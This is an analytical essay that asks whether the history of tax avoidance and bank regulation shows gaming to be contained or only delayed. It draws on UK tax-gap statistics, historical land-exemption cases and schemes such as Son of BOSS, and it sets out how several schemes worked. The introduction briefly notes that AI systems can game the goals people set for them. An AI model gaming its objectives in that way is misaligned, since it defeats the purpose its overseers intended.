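# Does the history of tax avoidance and bank regulation show that gaming is limited, or only delayed?

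## What would show that gaming is limited, and what would show that it is only delayed?

Tax avoidance is the use of the wording of tax law to pay less tax than lawmakers intended. Bank regulation limits the risks that banks may take with other people's money, and supervisors, who are officials with access to the banks' books, enforce the limits. In both fields, public officials write the rules, and firms then pay clever people, often far more than the officials earn, to game them. Gaming means meeting the letter of a rule or a measure while defeating its purpose. British judges were already ruling on such conduct in 1936.

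People agree that gaming happens but disagree about where it leads. States still collect most of the tax they are owed, and governments have shut down many of the arrangements they found, so one can read the record as showing that gaming is a limited nuisance. But governments often acted only after large losses, and in 2008 the banking system came close to collapse under rules meant to prevent that. The question now also applies to AI systems, which can game the goals people set for them. Bruce Schneier, in *Hacking the Tax Code*, compares tax law to software with bugs and asks how many loopholes a machine-learning system would find if someone set it to look for them.

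### Avoidance, evasion and regulatory arbitrage

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, defines avoidance as using tax law to get an advantage "that Parliament never intended". The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012), an audit of HMRC's work for Parliament, distinguishes avoidance from tax planning, disputes over legal interpretation, and evasion. A saver who uses a tax-free account that Parliament created for savers is planning, which is acceptable. A company that disagrees with HMRC about how to divide profits within its group has a dispute over legal interpretation. An employer avoids tax by paying staff through "loans" that nobody expects them to repay, since the law does not tax loans as income. Evasion, such as hiding income, is illegal and depends on concealment, whereas an avoider can show HMRC every document and still claim to owe nothing.

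The line between tax planning and tax avoidance is blurry because it depends on what Parliament intended and no statute defines avoidance. In the Duke of Westminster's case in 1936, the courts held that people may arrange their affairs to keep their tax low. From 1981, beginning with the Ramsay case, judges became more willing to consider a chain of transactions as a whole and to ask what the law was for. But in 2011 Lord Justice Thomas still ruled for taxpayers who had gained benefits that he said Parliament "cannot possibly have intended".

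The usual measure of losses is the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and firms should pay and the tax they do pay. It includes much more than gaming. Of the £32 billion gap that HMRC estimated for 2010–11, avoidance made up £5 billion, evasion £4 billion and disputes over interpretation £4 billion. Most of the rest came from mistakes, carelessness, unpaid bills, undeclared work and organised crime.

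The closest equivalent of tax avoidance in banking and company law is regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring a business so that the same risk or income falls under a lighter rule. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes it as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Suppose a rule makes a bank fund £8 of every £100 it lends with its shareholders' money, so that shareholders take the first losses. The bank sells £100 million of loans to a company that the rule does not cover, and promises to buy back any loan that goes bad. Every document may be in order, and the bank bears the same risk as before, but the rule no longer requires the £8 million of shareholders' money that it required before the sale.

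### One scheme from design to imitation

A scheme is a repeatable arrangement, usually sold by advisers, that produces an advantage the rule-makers did not intend. The following example is invented but resembles the partnership schemes that the National Audit Office described.

Parliament wants old theatres restored, so it lets anyone who loses money restoring one set the loss against their other income. An adviser notices that the law does not restrict where the money comes from. He forms a partnership and invites wealthy people to join for £20,000 each. For each partner, the partnership also borrows £80,000 from a lender the adviser controls and pays it to a building contractor he also controls. The contractor returns it to the lender the same afternoon. On paper each partner has lost £100,000. At a tax rate of 45 per cent, that loss saves each partner £45,000 in tax, a profit of £25,000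 on the stake. The adviser keeps £15,000 of each stake as his fee and the theatre gets £5,000.

The promoter then sells the scheme, and may pay introducers to find customers. He buys a barrister's opinion that the scheme works, and may put part of the fee into a fund for defending it in court. Each year the scheme has about 1,100 customers and costs the state roughly £50 million.

HMRC may learn of the scheme quickly or slowly. Since 2004, British promoters have had to report certain types of scheme to HMRC under the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime, and customers must put the scheme's number on their tax returns. If a promoter doesn't report a scheme, HMRC may not learn of it until customers file their returns, which can be more than 18 months later. In the regime's first eight years, HMRC secured only 11 penalties for non-disclosure, each of £5,000, partly because a barrister's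 opinion counted as a reasonable excuse. Ross Martin's *Criminal sanctions warranted for promoters of tax avoidance* reports that, after a consultation in 2025, the government proposed a criminal offence instead.

A court can close a scheme by ruling that it never worked, or Parliament can close it by changing the law. Parliament can be fast. In March 2012 a promoter disclosed a scheme that manufactured property losses, and eight days later a minister announced the change that stopped it. Litigation is slow. In August 2012 most of HMRC's open avoidance cases were between one and five years old, and a few went back to the early 1990s. Schneier points to another possibility, in which nobody blocks or approves the trick and it gradually becomes normal practice.

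If Parliament does bar the relief to anyone who takes no part in running the theatre, the promoter redraws the scheme around another relief that the new wording misses, and writes to his old customers. HMRC counted 82 variants of the partnership loss scheme. When a March 2007 law restricted them, promoters turned to schemes that manufactured interest deductions.

### The two readings

On the bounded reading, the promoter's next letter does not matter much. Gaming, like shoplifting, never ends, but the overseers need only keep its cost at a level the system can bear indefinitely. Supporters of this reading can point to signs that they do. Tax Journal (2016) counted 38 avoidance cases in the higher tax courts between June 2012 and May 2016, of which taxpayers won seven, and judged that abusive planning had fallen drastically. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS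 Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Elizabeth Pollman found it puzzling that firms do not engage in more arbitrage, given how well it pays.

If gaming is only delayed, closing a loophole stops it for a while, but the gamers learn, and losses build up out of sight until they exceed what the system can pay. Supporters of this reading can point to *Tax avoidance schemes* (2013), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the members of Parliament who examine public spending. The report found that promoters signed up as many clients as possible before the law changed, then moved on and did it again. "It is a game of cat and mouse and HMRC is losing," said Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee. Schemes that pay wages as loans have lasted especially long. Parliament legislated against them in 2011, but TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* still described them in March 2024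 as some way from defeat.

Both readings are consistent with a cat-and-mouse game, though. Someone who holds the bounded reading can accept all of Hodge's complaint and reply that the losses have stayed about the same for years. That reading predicts a long contest with no winner. Evidence for the delayed reading would have to show losses that grow faster than the system does, or a loss that arrives all at once.

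### Four tests

One test is whether the loss from gaming grows relative to the system. A steady or falling share favours the view that gaming is limited, and a rising share favours the view that it is only delayed. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) estimates that the British tax gap rose from £32.8 billion in 2005–06 to £59.2 billion in 2024–25, but fell from 7.5 to 6.4 per cent of all the tax due. HMRC reasonably prefers the percentage, because inflation and growth raise the cash figure even when people comply just as well as before.

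However, the share depends on how HMRC defines the tax gap. TaxWatch (2019), a British research group, objected that HMRC measures the gap against its own view of what Parliament intended, so a more lenient HMRC would report a smaller gap. The measure also leaves out profit shifting, the practice by which multinational companies move profits to low-tax countries. Gaming that has become normal, in Schneier's sense, could therefore drop out of the statistics. A falling tax gap is decent evidence that the state still collects its revenue, but much weaker evidence that gaming has declined.

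One measure is the lag between a scheme's first use and the date it is effectively shut. The trend in this lag is more informative than its length at any one time, because slow closure can be tolerable if each scheme is small. If schemes take longer and longer to shut, the overseers are falling behind. Two errors can make the lag look shorter than it is. Records often start when HMRC learned of a scheme, which may be well after its first sale. An average over closed schemes also omits those still running, which tend to be the most durable.

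**Does closing a scheme end the gaming or displace it?** Displacement is the movement of gaming to another scheme, asset, country or firm. *Tax avoidance*, Antony Seely's 2015 briefing for members of Parliament, discusses the problem under the heading "squeezing the balloon". The test is to compare total losses across all routes before and after a closure. If a closure stops £100 million of avoidance and £30 million reappears elsewhere, it was worthwhile; if £100 million reappears, it saved nothing. Displacement across a border is easy to miss because the country that closed the route records a success, while the loss shows up in another country's accounts.

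**Can the system recover the loss, or at least survive it?** When HMRC wins in court, the theatre investors repay their £45,000 with interest. They have had the use of the money in the meantime and the promoter keeps his fee, but the state recovers most of its loss. If the scheme worked under the old wording and Parliament changed the law only for the future, the state never gets the tax back, but it can carry on without it. A bank that fails because it hid its risks is a worse case, because closing the loophole afterwards does not replace the money it lost, and its failure may bring down other banks. A loss that nobody can recover or survive is enough to show that gaming was only delayed, whatever the other tests show.

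### A small model of the standing loss

A formula from queueing theory connects the tests on growth, lag and displacement. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) restates John Little's 1961 theorem that the average number of items in a system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 100 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop holds 50 customers on average. Schemes arrive when promoters launch them and leave when the authorities shut them down. Applying the law to schemes is an illustration, and all the numbers below are invented.

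The standing loss is the yearly loss from all the schemes open at one time:

standing loss = new schemes per year × average lag in years × yearly loss per scheme

If ten new schemes appear each year, and each stays open for six years and costs the state £50 million a year, like the theatre partnership, then sixty schemes are open at any time and the state loses £3 billion a year. That is half of one per cent of revenue for a state that collects £600 billion a year. The state can bear this loss as long as the number of new schemes, the time they stay open and the annual cost of each do not rise.

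If promoters instead launch 100 schemes a year, perhaps because designing them has become cheap, the same lag leaves 600 schemes open and the loss is £30 billion, or 5 per cent of revenue. Little notes that when the arrival rate is given, the only way to reduce the number of items in a system is to shorten the time each one spends there. To bring the loss back to £3 billion, the authorities must again hold the number of open schemes to 60, which means shutting each one after 0.6 of a year, or about seven months, ten times as fast as before.

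The rise also takes time to appear. If every scheme lasts exactly six years, then one year after the jump only 150 schemes are open and the loss is £7.5 billion. The loss reaches £30 billion in the sixth year, so anyone who judged by the first year would badly underestimate it.

The number of new schemes, the lag before they are closed and their average cost are not independent. The British government hoped that DOTAS would cut the supply of schemes as well as the lag, since a promoter with less time to sell earns less from each design. But closing a scheme can also prompt a replacement, which adds to the supply. The losses also depend on which schemes are closed quickly. Suppose ten new schemes appear each year, half costing £90 million a year each and half £10 million. If the authorities close the big ones in two years and the small ones in ten, the standing loss is £1.4 billion. If they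 do the reverse, it is £4.6 billion, although the average lag is still six years and the average cost still £50 million. Authorities that cannot close every scheme quickly can therefore reduce losses considerably by acting fastest on the costliest ones.

The model leaves out any single loss so large that no later correction helps. Suppose that one scheme in a thousand, on top of its yearly cost, causes a one-time loss of £500 billion, most of a year's revenue for the imaginary state. With ten schemes a year, such a loss happens about once a century. That averages £5 billion a year, more than the standing loss from ordinary schemes, yet any given thirty years have about a 74 per cent chance of containing no such loss. Historians of those thirty years would usually find a steady loss of £3 billion a year and conclude, on good evidence, that the overseers had gaming under control. At 100 schemes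 a year, the chance of thirty years without such a loss drops to about 5 per cent. Shutting schemes in seven months would bring the standing loss back to £3 billion a year, but it would not prevent a catastrophe in a scheme's first week.

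## Have tax systems kept their revenue despite avoidance?

Britain has kept its tax revenue despite avoidance, at least since 2005. HMRC estimates that it collected 93.6 per cent of the tax due for 2024–25, up from 92.5 per cent for 2005–06. The tax due more than doubled over that period, from £438.2 billion to £924.4 billion. If people still underpaid at the 2005–06 rate, HMRC would now be missing about £69 billion a year instead of £59 billion.

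The gap fell proportionately most for value added tax (VAT), the main British sales tax, from 14.1 to 6.6 per cent. For excise duties it fell from 8.3 to 5.5 per cent. For income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax together, it rose from 4.5 per cent to a peak of 5.3 per cent in 2013–14 and has since fallen to 4.0 per cent.

The gap for corporation tax, the tax on company profits, has by contrast risen to 18.1 per cent. Its low point was 6.4 per cent in 2011–12, according to *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), a summary by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. The gap for all other taxes combined is about 4.7 per cent.

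Small businesses account for most of the unpaid corporation tax. HMRC estimates that they fail to pay 44.6 per cent of what they owe, which comes to £17.3 billion of the £21 billion total. Large businesses fail to pay 4.3 per cent, down from 8.7 per cent in 2005–06 but up from a low of 3.0 per cent in 2017–18. The National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026) reports that, across all taxes, the gap between what large businesses owe and what they pay fell from £7.5 billion in 2005–06 to £5.8 billion in 2023–24, or from 1.7 to 0.7 per cent of all the tax due. This group is only about 2,000 companies, but 39 per cent of HMRC's revenue passes through them, and they can afford the best advisers in the country. If skilled gaming were outpacing enforcement, it should show up here first. I think this is the best evidence in the British figures that gaming is limited.

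Estimated tax compliance has changed less in the United States than in Britain. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates both the gross gap, which is the tax not paid on time, and the net gap, which is what remains unpaid after late payments and enforcement. In October 2024 it projected a gross gap of $696 billion and a net gap of $606 billion for the 2022 tax year. That means Americans paid about 85 per cent of their federal tax on time and about 87 per cent in the end. IRS estimates of the on-time share going back to 2001 all lie between roughly 82 and 85 per cent. These estimates are limited evidence that compliance has stayed steady, because the IRS produces its newest figures by applying compliance rates from older audits to current incomes. The American and British gaps are not directly comparable, because the two tax authorities cover different taxes and use different methods.

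### How far to trust the British figures

HMRC revises its estimates for past years every summer, and some revisions are as large as the trend the estimates are meant to measure.

| Tax year | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 5.6% (2019) | 5.0% (2020), 5.2% (2026) |
| 2022–23 | 4.8% (2024) | 5.7% (2025), 6.6% (2026) |
| 2023–24 | 5.3% (2025) | 6.0% (2026) |

The two most recent rows come from HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), the press release that accompanied the June figures. HMRC added £6 billion to its estimate for 2023–24 within a year. If it eventually raises the 2024–25 figure by as much as it has raised the figure for 2022–23, the gap will be 8.2 per cent, and the whole improvement since 2005–06 will have gone. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) argues that HMRC almost always revises upwards, which is true of recent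 years but not of the whole record. In July 2020 HMRC cut its estimate for 2017–18 by more than half a percentage point. The National Audit Office's *Tackling the tax gap* (2020) found that the same round of revisions reversed an earlier trend, showing that the gap rose in 2013–14, when HMRC had first reported a fall.

The small-company estimate is the weakest part of the total tax gap and makes up nearly a third of it. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) points out that HMRC bases it on random audits of just 337 tax returns, and that HMRC's own lower and upper bounds are £9 billion and £23 billion. HMRC now rates the estimate as highly uncertain, which raised the share of the whole gap with a "high" uncertainty rating from about 8 to 35 per cent in a single edition. The trend is also in doubt. Auditors found under-declared tax in 20 per cent of small companies' returns for 2018–19 and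 55 per cent for 2022–23. HMRC thinks better auditing explains part of the jump but cannot say how much, and it urges "significant caution" in comparing years before and after the change. The rise in the corporation tax gap from 6.4 to 18.1 per cent may therefore be largely the result of better detection. If so, HMRC understated the gap in the early years, and the gap has fallen more since 2005–06 than the figures show, which would support the view that gaming is limited. HMRC's policy chief has said that the gap has probably been "broadly stable" over the last few years after allowing for this, but TaxWatch complains that HMRC has not explained the adjustment in any detail.

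A difference of one percentage point in this series is therefore too small to rely on. The series can support the looser claim that the measured gap has stayed between 5 and 8 per cent of the tax due for about twenty years. Nothing in the revisions so far suggests that the gap doubles every few years.

### How little of the gap is gaming

A stable tax gap is evidence about gaming only if gaming makes up a large part of the gap, and HMRC estimates that it makes up very little. In its 2025 edition HMRC put all avoidance in 2023–24 at £0.7 billion, about 1 per cent of the gap and the smallest of the eight kinds of behaviour that it lists. Schemes that promoters sell to the public accounted for about £0.2 billion of that. Carelessness made up 31 per cent of the gap and honest error 15 per cent. If avoidance had been ten times larger, the gap would have been about £6.3 billion larger, which is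 close to the amount that HMRC added to the same year's figure in its next edition. A tenfold rise in avoidance could therefore have gone unnoticed, because it would have changed the total by about as much as an ordinary revision.

The avoidance estimate is more useful on its own, and at first it seems to give considerable support to the view that gaming is limited. HMRC's *Tax gap estimates for 2017-18* (2019) put avoidance at £4.9 billion in 2005–06 and £1.8 billion in 2017–18, and the later figure of £0.7 billion continues the fall. Part of the latest drop reflects a 2025 change in how HMRC estimates income tax avoidance, which shrank the category. But a fall from nearly £5 billion while the tax due doubled is hard to explain by method alone, and it fits the run of court victories that Tax Journal counted.

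The avoidance figure depends on where HMRC draws the line between avoidance and disputes over legal interpretation, which it counts separately. These disputes made up 12 per cent of the tax gap in 2023–24, or about £5.6 billion, eight times the avoidance figure. The National Audit Office reports that they account for about half of the large-business gap. Some will be honest disagreements about hard law. Others may be aggressive planning that companies' lawyers made look like honest disagreement, and nobody outside HMRC can tell in what proportion. Large businesses also have £70.1 billion of tax under consideration in open enquiries, twelve times their measured yearly gap. That sum covers several years and is an upper limit on what might be due, so much of it will turn out not to be owed.

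TaxWatch's *What should we learn from multinationals about how to tax billionaires?* (2026) uses one case to argue that HMRC misclassifies its disputes. HMRC has charged the commodities group Glencore £1.15 billion in extra tax for 2019 to 2022, under rules written against artificial arrangements. Glencore denies avoidance. TaxWatch compares the charge with HMRC's estimate of all large-business avoidance in those years, about £700 million, and concludes that something must be missing from the estimate. I think the comparison proves less than that. The estimate is part of HMRC's tax gap, which excludes tax recovered through enquiries, and Glencore seems to have paid most of the bill already, since TaxWatch warns that HMRC may have to repay the money if it loses. Still, the case shows how much can depend on one dispute. If HMRC loses, the payments in question become lawful, and the amount that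 left the country will never appear in the tax gap.

TaxWatch's *HMRC's "Tax Gap"* (2019) noted that when HMRC loses a case over a scheme, it stops counting later users of that scheme in the tax gap, because they now legally owe nothing. The measured gap therefore shrinks when avoiders win in court. HMRC also leaves out loopholes that it knows about but has no legal power to challenge.

In some areas, HMRC has also looked harder and found more than it expected. In 2021 Parliament made online marketplaces responsible for VAT on goods that overseas sellers sold through them. According to TaxWatch's *The gap in the Tax Gap* (2025), this brought in £1.5 billion a year, five times what HMRC had thought sellers were evading. HMRC attributed part of the difference to the growth of online shopping after the pandemic, but internet sales had grown by only about 40 per cent since 2019. Similarly, HMRC's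 enquiries raised £5.2 billion from wealthy taxpayers in 2023–24, far more than in earlier years, while its estimate of what they still failed to pay hardly changed. It is more likely that HMRC had been underestimating their unpaid tax all along than that the wealthy suddenly became much less honest and HMRC caught nearly all of the increase. These examples concern evasion at least as much as avoidance, and people hear about underestimates more often than overestimates, so one can't simply multiply the whole gap by five. But they suggest that HMRC's estimates of the hidden parts of the gap are more likely to be too low than too high.

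### Profit shifting and the edge of the law

TaxWatch is only partly right that the tax gap leaves out multinational profit shifting, which probably costs Britain billions of pounds a year. Suppose a British company pays its Swiss sister company an inflated price for advice, which moves profit to Switzerland. British law requires companies in the same group to charge each other realistic prices, so the tax lost on the inflated part is still due and belongs in the gap. HMRC pursues such cases. The tax it had under enquiry in 2020–21 included £8.1 billion related to prices and loans within groups and £1.2 billion related to multinationals eroding the British tax base.

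But if the group moves its profits by a route that British law permits, no British tax is due and the tax gap does not change. The National Audit Office confirmed in 2020 that HMRC's definition of the gap excludes international arrangements that UK law cannot address. So TaxWatch's 2026 wording, that the gap excludes many kinds of profit shifting that are within current law, is more accurate than its 2019 complaint. The gap measures how well people obey the tax law as it stands, so it leaves out gaming that the law ends up allowing, which is the most successful kind. The International Monetary Fund advised HMRC in 2013 to also estimate a wider "policy gap", which would count the revenue lost through reliefs and loopholes. HMRC had not done so by 2019.

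### Revenue as a share of the economy

A cruder measure, which does not depend on legal definitions, is a country's total tax revenue divided by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. Lawful avoidance lowers this ratio just as evasion does.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has compiled figures for tax revenue as a share of national income since 1965. The average has risen from about 25 per cent then to about 34 per cent now, close to the highest on record. Britain's share rose from about 30 to about 35 per cent, while the American share has moved between roughly 23 and 29 per cent without much of a trend. The average rose even though tax advice became a large international industry, capital became free to cross most borders, and promoters learned to sell avoidance schemes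 by the thousand. This is hard to reconcile with the view that gaming must eventually erode the tax base.

Steady total revenue is limited evidence that tax systems have contained gaming, because a government that loses money on one tax can raise another, and the total may hold up while the burden moves to ordinary taxpayers who cannot game. American federal revenue from corporation tax fell from about 3.6 per cent of GDP in 1965 to about 1.6 per cent in 2023. Gaming was only one cause, since Congress also cut the main rate from 48 to 21 per cent and many firms stopped operating as taxable corporations. Across the OECD, taxes on general consumption such as VAT have grown from roughly an eighth of all revenue to a fifth. Shoppers have few ways to avoid these taxes, and employees whose tax comes out of their wages have only slightly more ways to avoid theirs.

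### States that lost their tax base

All of this evidence comes from states that lasted long enough to publish statistics. A country whose tax system collapsed would not be in the OECD average or estimate its tax gap. A fair test has to include states that lost their revenue. Historians know of several in which great landowners held more and more land on which the state collected little or nothing.

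Classical Japan is the clearest case of a tax system losing revenue to avoidance. In the eighth century the imperial court kept registers of the population, allotted rice land to farming households and taxed them. In 743 it allowed people who cleared new land to keep it permanently. Temples and noble families, who had the means to clear land, built up estates called *shōen*. Many of these paid tax at first, but over the following centuries their owners obtained exemptions, and later the right to keep the court's officials off the land. Small landholders then signed their fields over to a powerful temple or noble, kept the right to farm them, and paid the patron less than they would have paid the governor. The court tried repeatedly to stop this. In 1069 Emperor Go-Sanjō set up an office to examine the documents behind each estate, and it cancelled some. But within a few decades the imperial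 family was collecting estates too, and by the thirteenth century estates covered perhaps half of the country's farmland.

Older accounts blamed the greed of the nobility, but later historians have put more weight on the state's weakness and choices. William Wayne Farris, in *Population, Disease, and Land in Early Japan* (1985), stressed epidemics, above all the smallpox of 735–737, which killed a large part of the population and left fields empty. On his account, the law of 743 was a sensible attempt to get land back into use. The court often granted exemptions in place of salaries and subsidies it could no longer pay. Provincial governors, who were supposed to collect the tax, also granted exemptions, frequently to the great families who controlled their next appointment, so these families had no need to outwit them.

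The later Roman Empire looks broadly similar, but historians disagree much more about the cause. Chris Wickham, in *The Other Transition* (1984), gave an important part to the great landowners of the West, who evaded tax and sheltered peasants trying to escape it, until they had little use for the state. Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), mainly blamed invasion, arguing that the western government ran out of money because it lost the provinces that paid, above all North Africa, whose capital Carthage fell to the Vandals in 439. The eastern half of the empire also had enormous private estates, yet its government went on collecting taxes for two more centuries, until Persian and then Arab armies took its richest provinces. This makes it unlikely that sheltering by landowners was enough by itself to bring down the West, though it may have left the government with smaller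 reserves.

The emperors of Byzantium, the later eastern Roman empire, plainly feared the same thing. From the 920s they passed laws to stop "the powerful" from buying up the land of taxpaying villages, and in 996 Basil II let villagers reclaim land however long ago they had lost it. George Ostrogorsky, the most influential Byzantinist of the mid-twentieth century, thought that the great landowners won this struggle and ruined the state. Alan Harvey argued against him in *Economic Expansion in the Byzantine Empire, 900–1200* (1989) that the economy grew along with the great estates. Historians who agree with Harvey tend to attribute the later collapse to civil war and the loss of most of Anatolia to the Turks after 1071.

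Of the three, only Japan is a reasonably good example of a tax base that its own elite dissolved from within, and even there disease and the court's poverty contributed. It still shows that this can happen. The tax gap would have been a poor warning, because most of the exempt estates were exempt by law. A twelfth-century tax authority that measured the gap between tax due and tax paid might have found it small, and shrinking with each new exemption. Revenue as a share of the harvest would have revealed the loss, so the OECD ratio is better evidence against a similar outcome today than the British tax gap is. More than three centuries passed between the law of 743 and Go-Sanjō's attempt to take the estates back, and an observer who studied any twenty years of that period, about the length of the British series, could easily have missed the trend.

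## How long did schemes run before they were shut, and what did they cost?

Japan's imperial court lost its tax base over centuries as exemptions accumulated. Individual schemes run for years or decades, and can be dated from court records and official audits. The authority first has to notice a scheme, then stop it with a new law, a court victory or many audits. Better information shortens only the time it takes to notice.

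### Australia's empty companies

In the 1970s an Australian company with a profit of $100,000 owed $46,000 in tax. Its owner could pay the tax and keep $54,000, or sell the company to a promoter for $90,000 just before the tax fell due. The promoter took out the $100,000, made $10,000, and handed the empty company to someone with no money and no interest in its affairs. The tax office could still send the company a bill, but the company had no money left to pay it, and its account books had often disappeared. Australians called this sending a company to the bottom of the harbour.

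Lawyers, accountants and professional company-strippers ran the trade. The High Court made it safer for sellers in February 1977, when it ruled in the Slutzkin case that an owner's proceeds from selling to a company-stripper were capital, which Australia mostly did not tax at the time. Promoters were in a weaker legal position, because some used dummy directors and false addresses, which turned avoidance into evasion.

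It is unclear when the authorities found out. Sutton (1989), in *Bottom of the Harbour Tax Evasion Schemes*, puts the discovery in 1980, during an inquiry into the Painters and Dockers, a waterfront union. But tax officials in Perth had sent files on stripped companies to government lawyers by the mid-1970s, and the lawyers did little with them. In 1980 Parliament made it a crime to strip a company so that it could not pay its tax. In 1982 the Treasurer, John Howard, got a retrospective law through Parliament to collect the tax from former owners. Many in his own party objected, because the sales had followed the letter of the law at the time.

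Estimates of the loss grew as investigations continued. In 1982 an inquiry for the state of Victoria counted 923 companies and about $200 million in avoided tax. Howard complained that its report gave the impression that the trade had continued after the government legislated. By 1987 the tax office had counted 6,688 companies and estimated the revenue involved at $500 million to $1 billion. The government recovered part of this from former owners, but there is no agreed total.

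### American shelters before 1986

Congress created much of the advantage behind the American tax shelters of the 1970s and early 1980s. From 1981 the owners of a building could deduct its cost over fifteen years, although most buildings last far longer. For example, a dentist who paid tax at 50 per cent could put $10,000 into a partnership that bought an apartment block, and the partnership could borrow another $90,000 for his share. The lender could claim only the building, so the dentist risked no more than his $10,000. If the rent covered the interest, and ignoring the value of the land, he could deduct $6,667 a year from his dental income, saving $16,667 in tax over five years.

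If the partnership then sold the block for what it had paid, the dentist owed capital gains tax of no more than 20 per cent, or $6,667, on the $33,333 he had deducted. He was still $10,000 ahead, having doubled his money.

Brokers and specialist firms sold doctors, lawyers and other well-paid people such partnerships, which owned apartments, oil wells, cattle, films and railway wagons. Congress had known about the problem since at least 1969, when it passed a minimum tax aimed at heavily sheltered incomes. In 1976 it limited deductions to the amount an investor stood to lose, but it exempted real estate. It added penalties for promoters in 1982 and made them register their shelters from 1984. By then IRS auditors had roughly 300,000 shelter returns open. A Treasury study of returns for 1983 found that 11 per cent of people with incomes above $250,000 had paid 5 per cent or less of that income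 in tax.

The passive-loss rules of 1986 ended the mass market in tax shelters. A passive loss is a loss from a business in which the taxpayer takes no real part. Since 1986 most people have been able to set such losses only against passive income, so the dentist's building could go on losing money on paper without cutting the tax on his dental fees. Examiners no longer had to decide which shelters had a genuine business purpose. The same Act also made shelters less attractive by cutting the top rate of tax from 50 to 28 per cent, spreading deductions for buildings over at least 27.5 years and ending the lower rate on capital gains. Economists therefore disagree about how much the passive-loss rules contributed.

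Nobody has a good figure for the total loss. Congress's estimators expected the passive-loss rules to raise tens of billions of dollars over five years, but some of the revenue lost to shelters was a subsidy Congress had intended for builders and drillers. The late correction was also expensive. Congress phased the rules in through 1990 to limit the damage, but buildings had lost much of their value as shelters, and some economists list the change among the causes of the property slump and savings bank failures that followed.

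### Son of BOSS

In 1999 three brothers from Kentucky sold their cable television businesses at a profit of about $40 million, then bought a slightly larger tax loss. *Transactions in Jade Trading Lacked Economic Substance; Penalties Upheld* (Tax Notes, 2007) reproduces the judgment in which a federal court explained how they did it.

Each brother bought an option on the euro from the insurer AIG for $15,000,020 and at the same time sold AIG a similar option for $14,850,018, so he paid only the difference of $150,002. He then put both options into a partnership. Tax law measures a gain or loss against the owner's "basis", which is roughly what he paid. Under a 1975 precedent, the option he had bought added to the basis of his partnership share, but the option he had sold did not reduce it, because nobody yet knew whether he would have to pay anything on it. His basis was therefore more than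 $15 million, and when he left the partnership and took out what his share was really worth, he claimed a loss of almost $15 million.

The options could not earn the taxpayer more than about $140,000, however high the euro rose, and he paid $934,100 in fees. The purchase makes sense only as a way to save tax. Wiping out his share of the profit for tax purposes saved him about $2.7 million at the 20 per cent rate on long-term capital gains.

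The accounting firm BDO Seidman got the idea from a hedge fund manager. Its sales manual listed the scheme under "Capital Gain or Ordinary Income Eliminators" and set the typical fee at 8 per cent of the gain. KPMG, a larger accounting firm, sold its own version, and law firms supplied legal opinions that the arrangement worked.

The IRS first came across Son of BOSS through irregularities found in audits and a confidential informant, according to *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Ordinary screening was poor at finding the scheme because the losses passed through partnerships and taxpayers scattered them among legitimate items on their returns. In August 2000 the IRS published *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis*, a notice that explained the scheme with a round-number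 example, disallowed the losses and required promoters to keep lists of their customers.

Son of BOSS was named after BOSS, short for "bond and option sales strategy", which the IRS challenged in a notice of December 1999. In *Grassley, Baucus Release Details of Plans to Ensure Continued "Son of Boss" Enforcement*, the Senate Finance Committee described Son of BOSS as a quick modification to get round that notice. The court's findings don't quite fit this account, because BDO heard of the design in early 1999 and had it in the manual by August, four months before the notice. At least one version of Son of BOSS was therefore already on sale when the IRS acted against BOSS.

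The August 2000 notice seems to have stopped most new sales within months. KPMG stopped selling its version to new customers in September 2000 but kept writing opinions for existing ones. Collecting the tax took much longer, because the IRS had to get customers' names from promoters, sometimes by taking them to court. The IRS normally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax. TIGTA analysed 1,958 returns and found that the IRS took an average of 877 days to finish with an investor after identifying him, and for more than half of that time the examination had not begun. At that pace, the IRS had to identify an investor within about seven months of his filing to finish in time. The IRS replied that it had deliberately delayed these cases to develop the legal issues and that they were not typical.

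In May 2004 the IRS offered a settlement. Investors had to give up the entire claimed loss and pay interest, and most also had to pay a penalty of 10 or 20 per cent, but they could deduct the fees they had paid. People who refused faced a penalty of up to 40 per cent. IRS (2005) announced that 1,165 people had paid $3.2 billion, and Financial Advisor later reported an IRS total of about $4 billion.

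That $4 billion includes interest and penalties, but the estimated loss of just over $6 billion does not, so the IRS recovered less than the two-thirds of lost tax that a direct comparison suggests. In 41 settlements that TIGTA checked, tax made up 84 per cent of what investors paid. If that proportion held throughout, the settlement recovered about $3.4 billion in tax, or a little over half of the loss. TIGTA did not choose the 41 cases at random, so the proportion may be different across all the settlements.

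Some people who refused the settlement did better than those who accepted it. By July 2005 the IRS had run out of time to assess 71 returns, worth $21.9 million in tax. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Home Concrete* that the IRS had three years, not six, to pursue an investor who had overstated his basis. According to Accounting Today's *Supreme Court Restricts IRS on Tax Shelter Enforcement*, about $1 billion was at stake in some 30 other Son of BOSS cases. Congress extended the limit to six years in 2015, too late to help with most returns from 1999 and 2000.

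### Britain's loans that nobody repaid

A British contractor who earned £60,000 a year could sign up with a company that collected his fees and employed him on paper. It might pay him £12,000 in wages, on which he owed almost no tax, and send £40,000 to an offshore trust, which then "lent" him money that nobody seriously expected him to repay. The promoter kept the other £8,000, leaving the contractor with £52,000, far more than he would have kept after tax on an ordinary salary. HMRC calls this disguised remuneration. Companies, including the football club Rangers, used similar trusts to pay executives and players.

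These arrangements date back to the late 1990s, and HMRC knew of them by 2004, when promoters had to start disclosing schemes. The 2011 law taxed loans of this kind as pay, and promoters responded with versions they claimed fell outside it. HMRC also lost the first two rounds of its case against Rangers before winning in the Supreme Court in July 2017.

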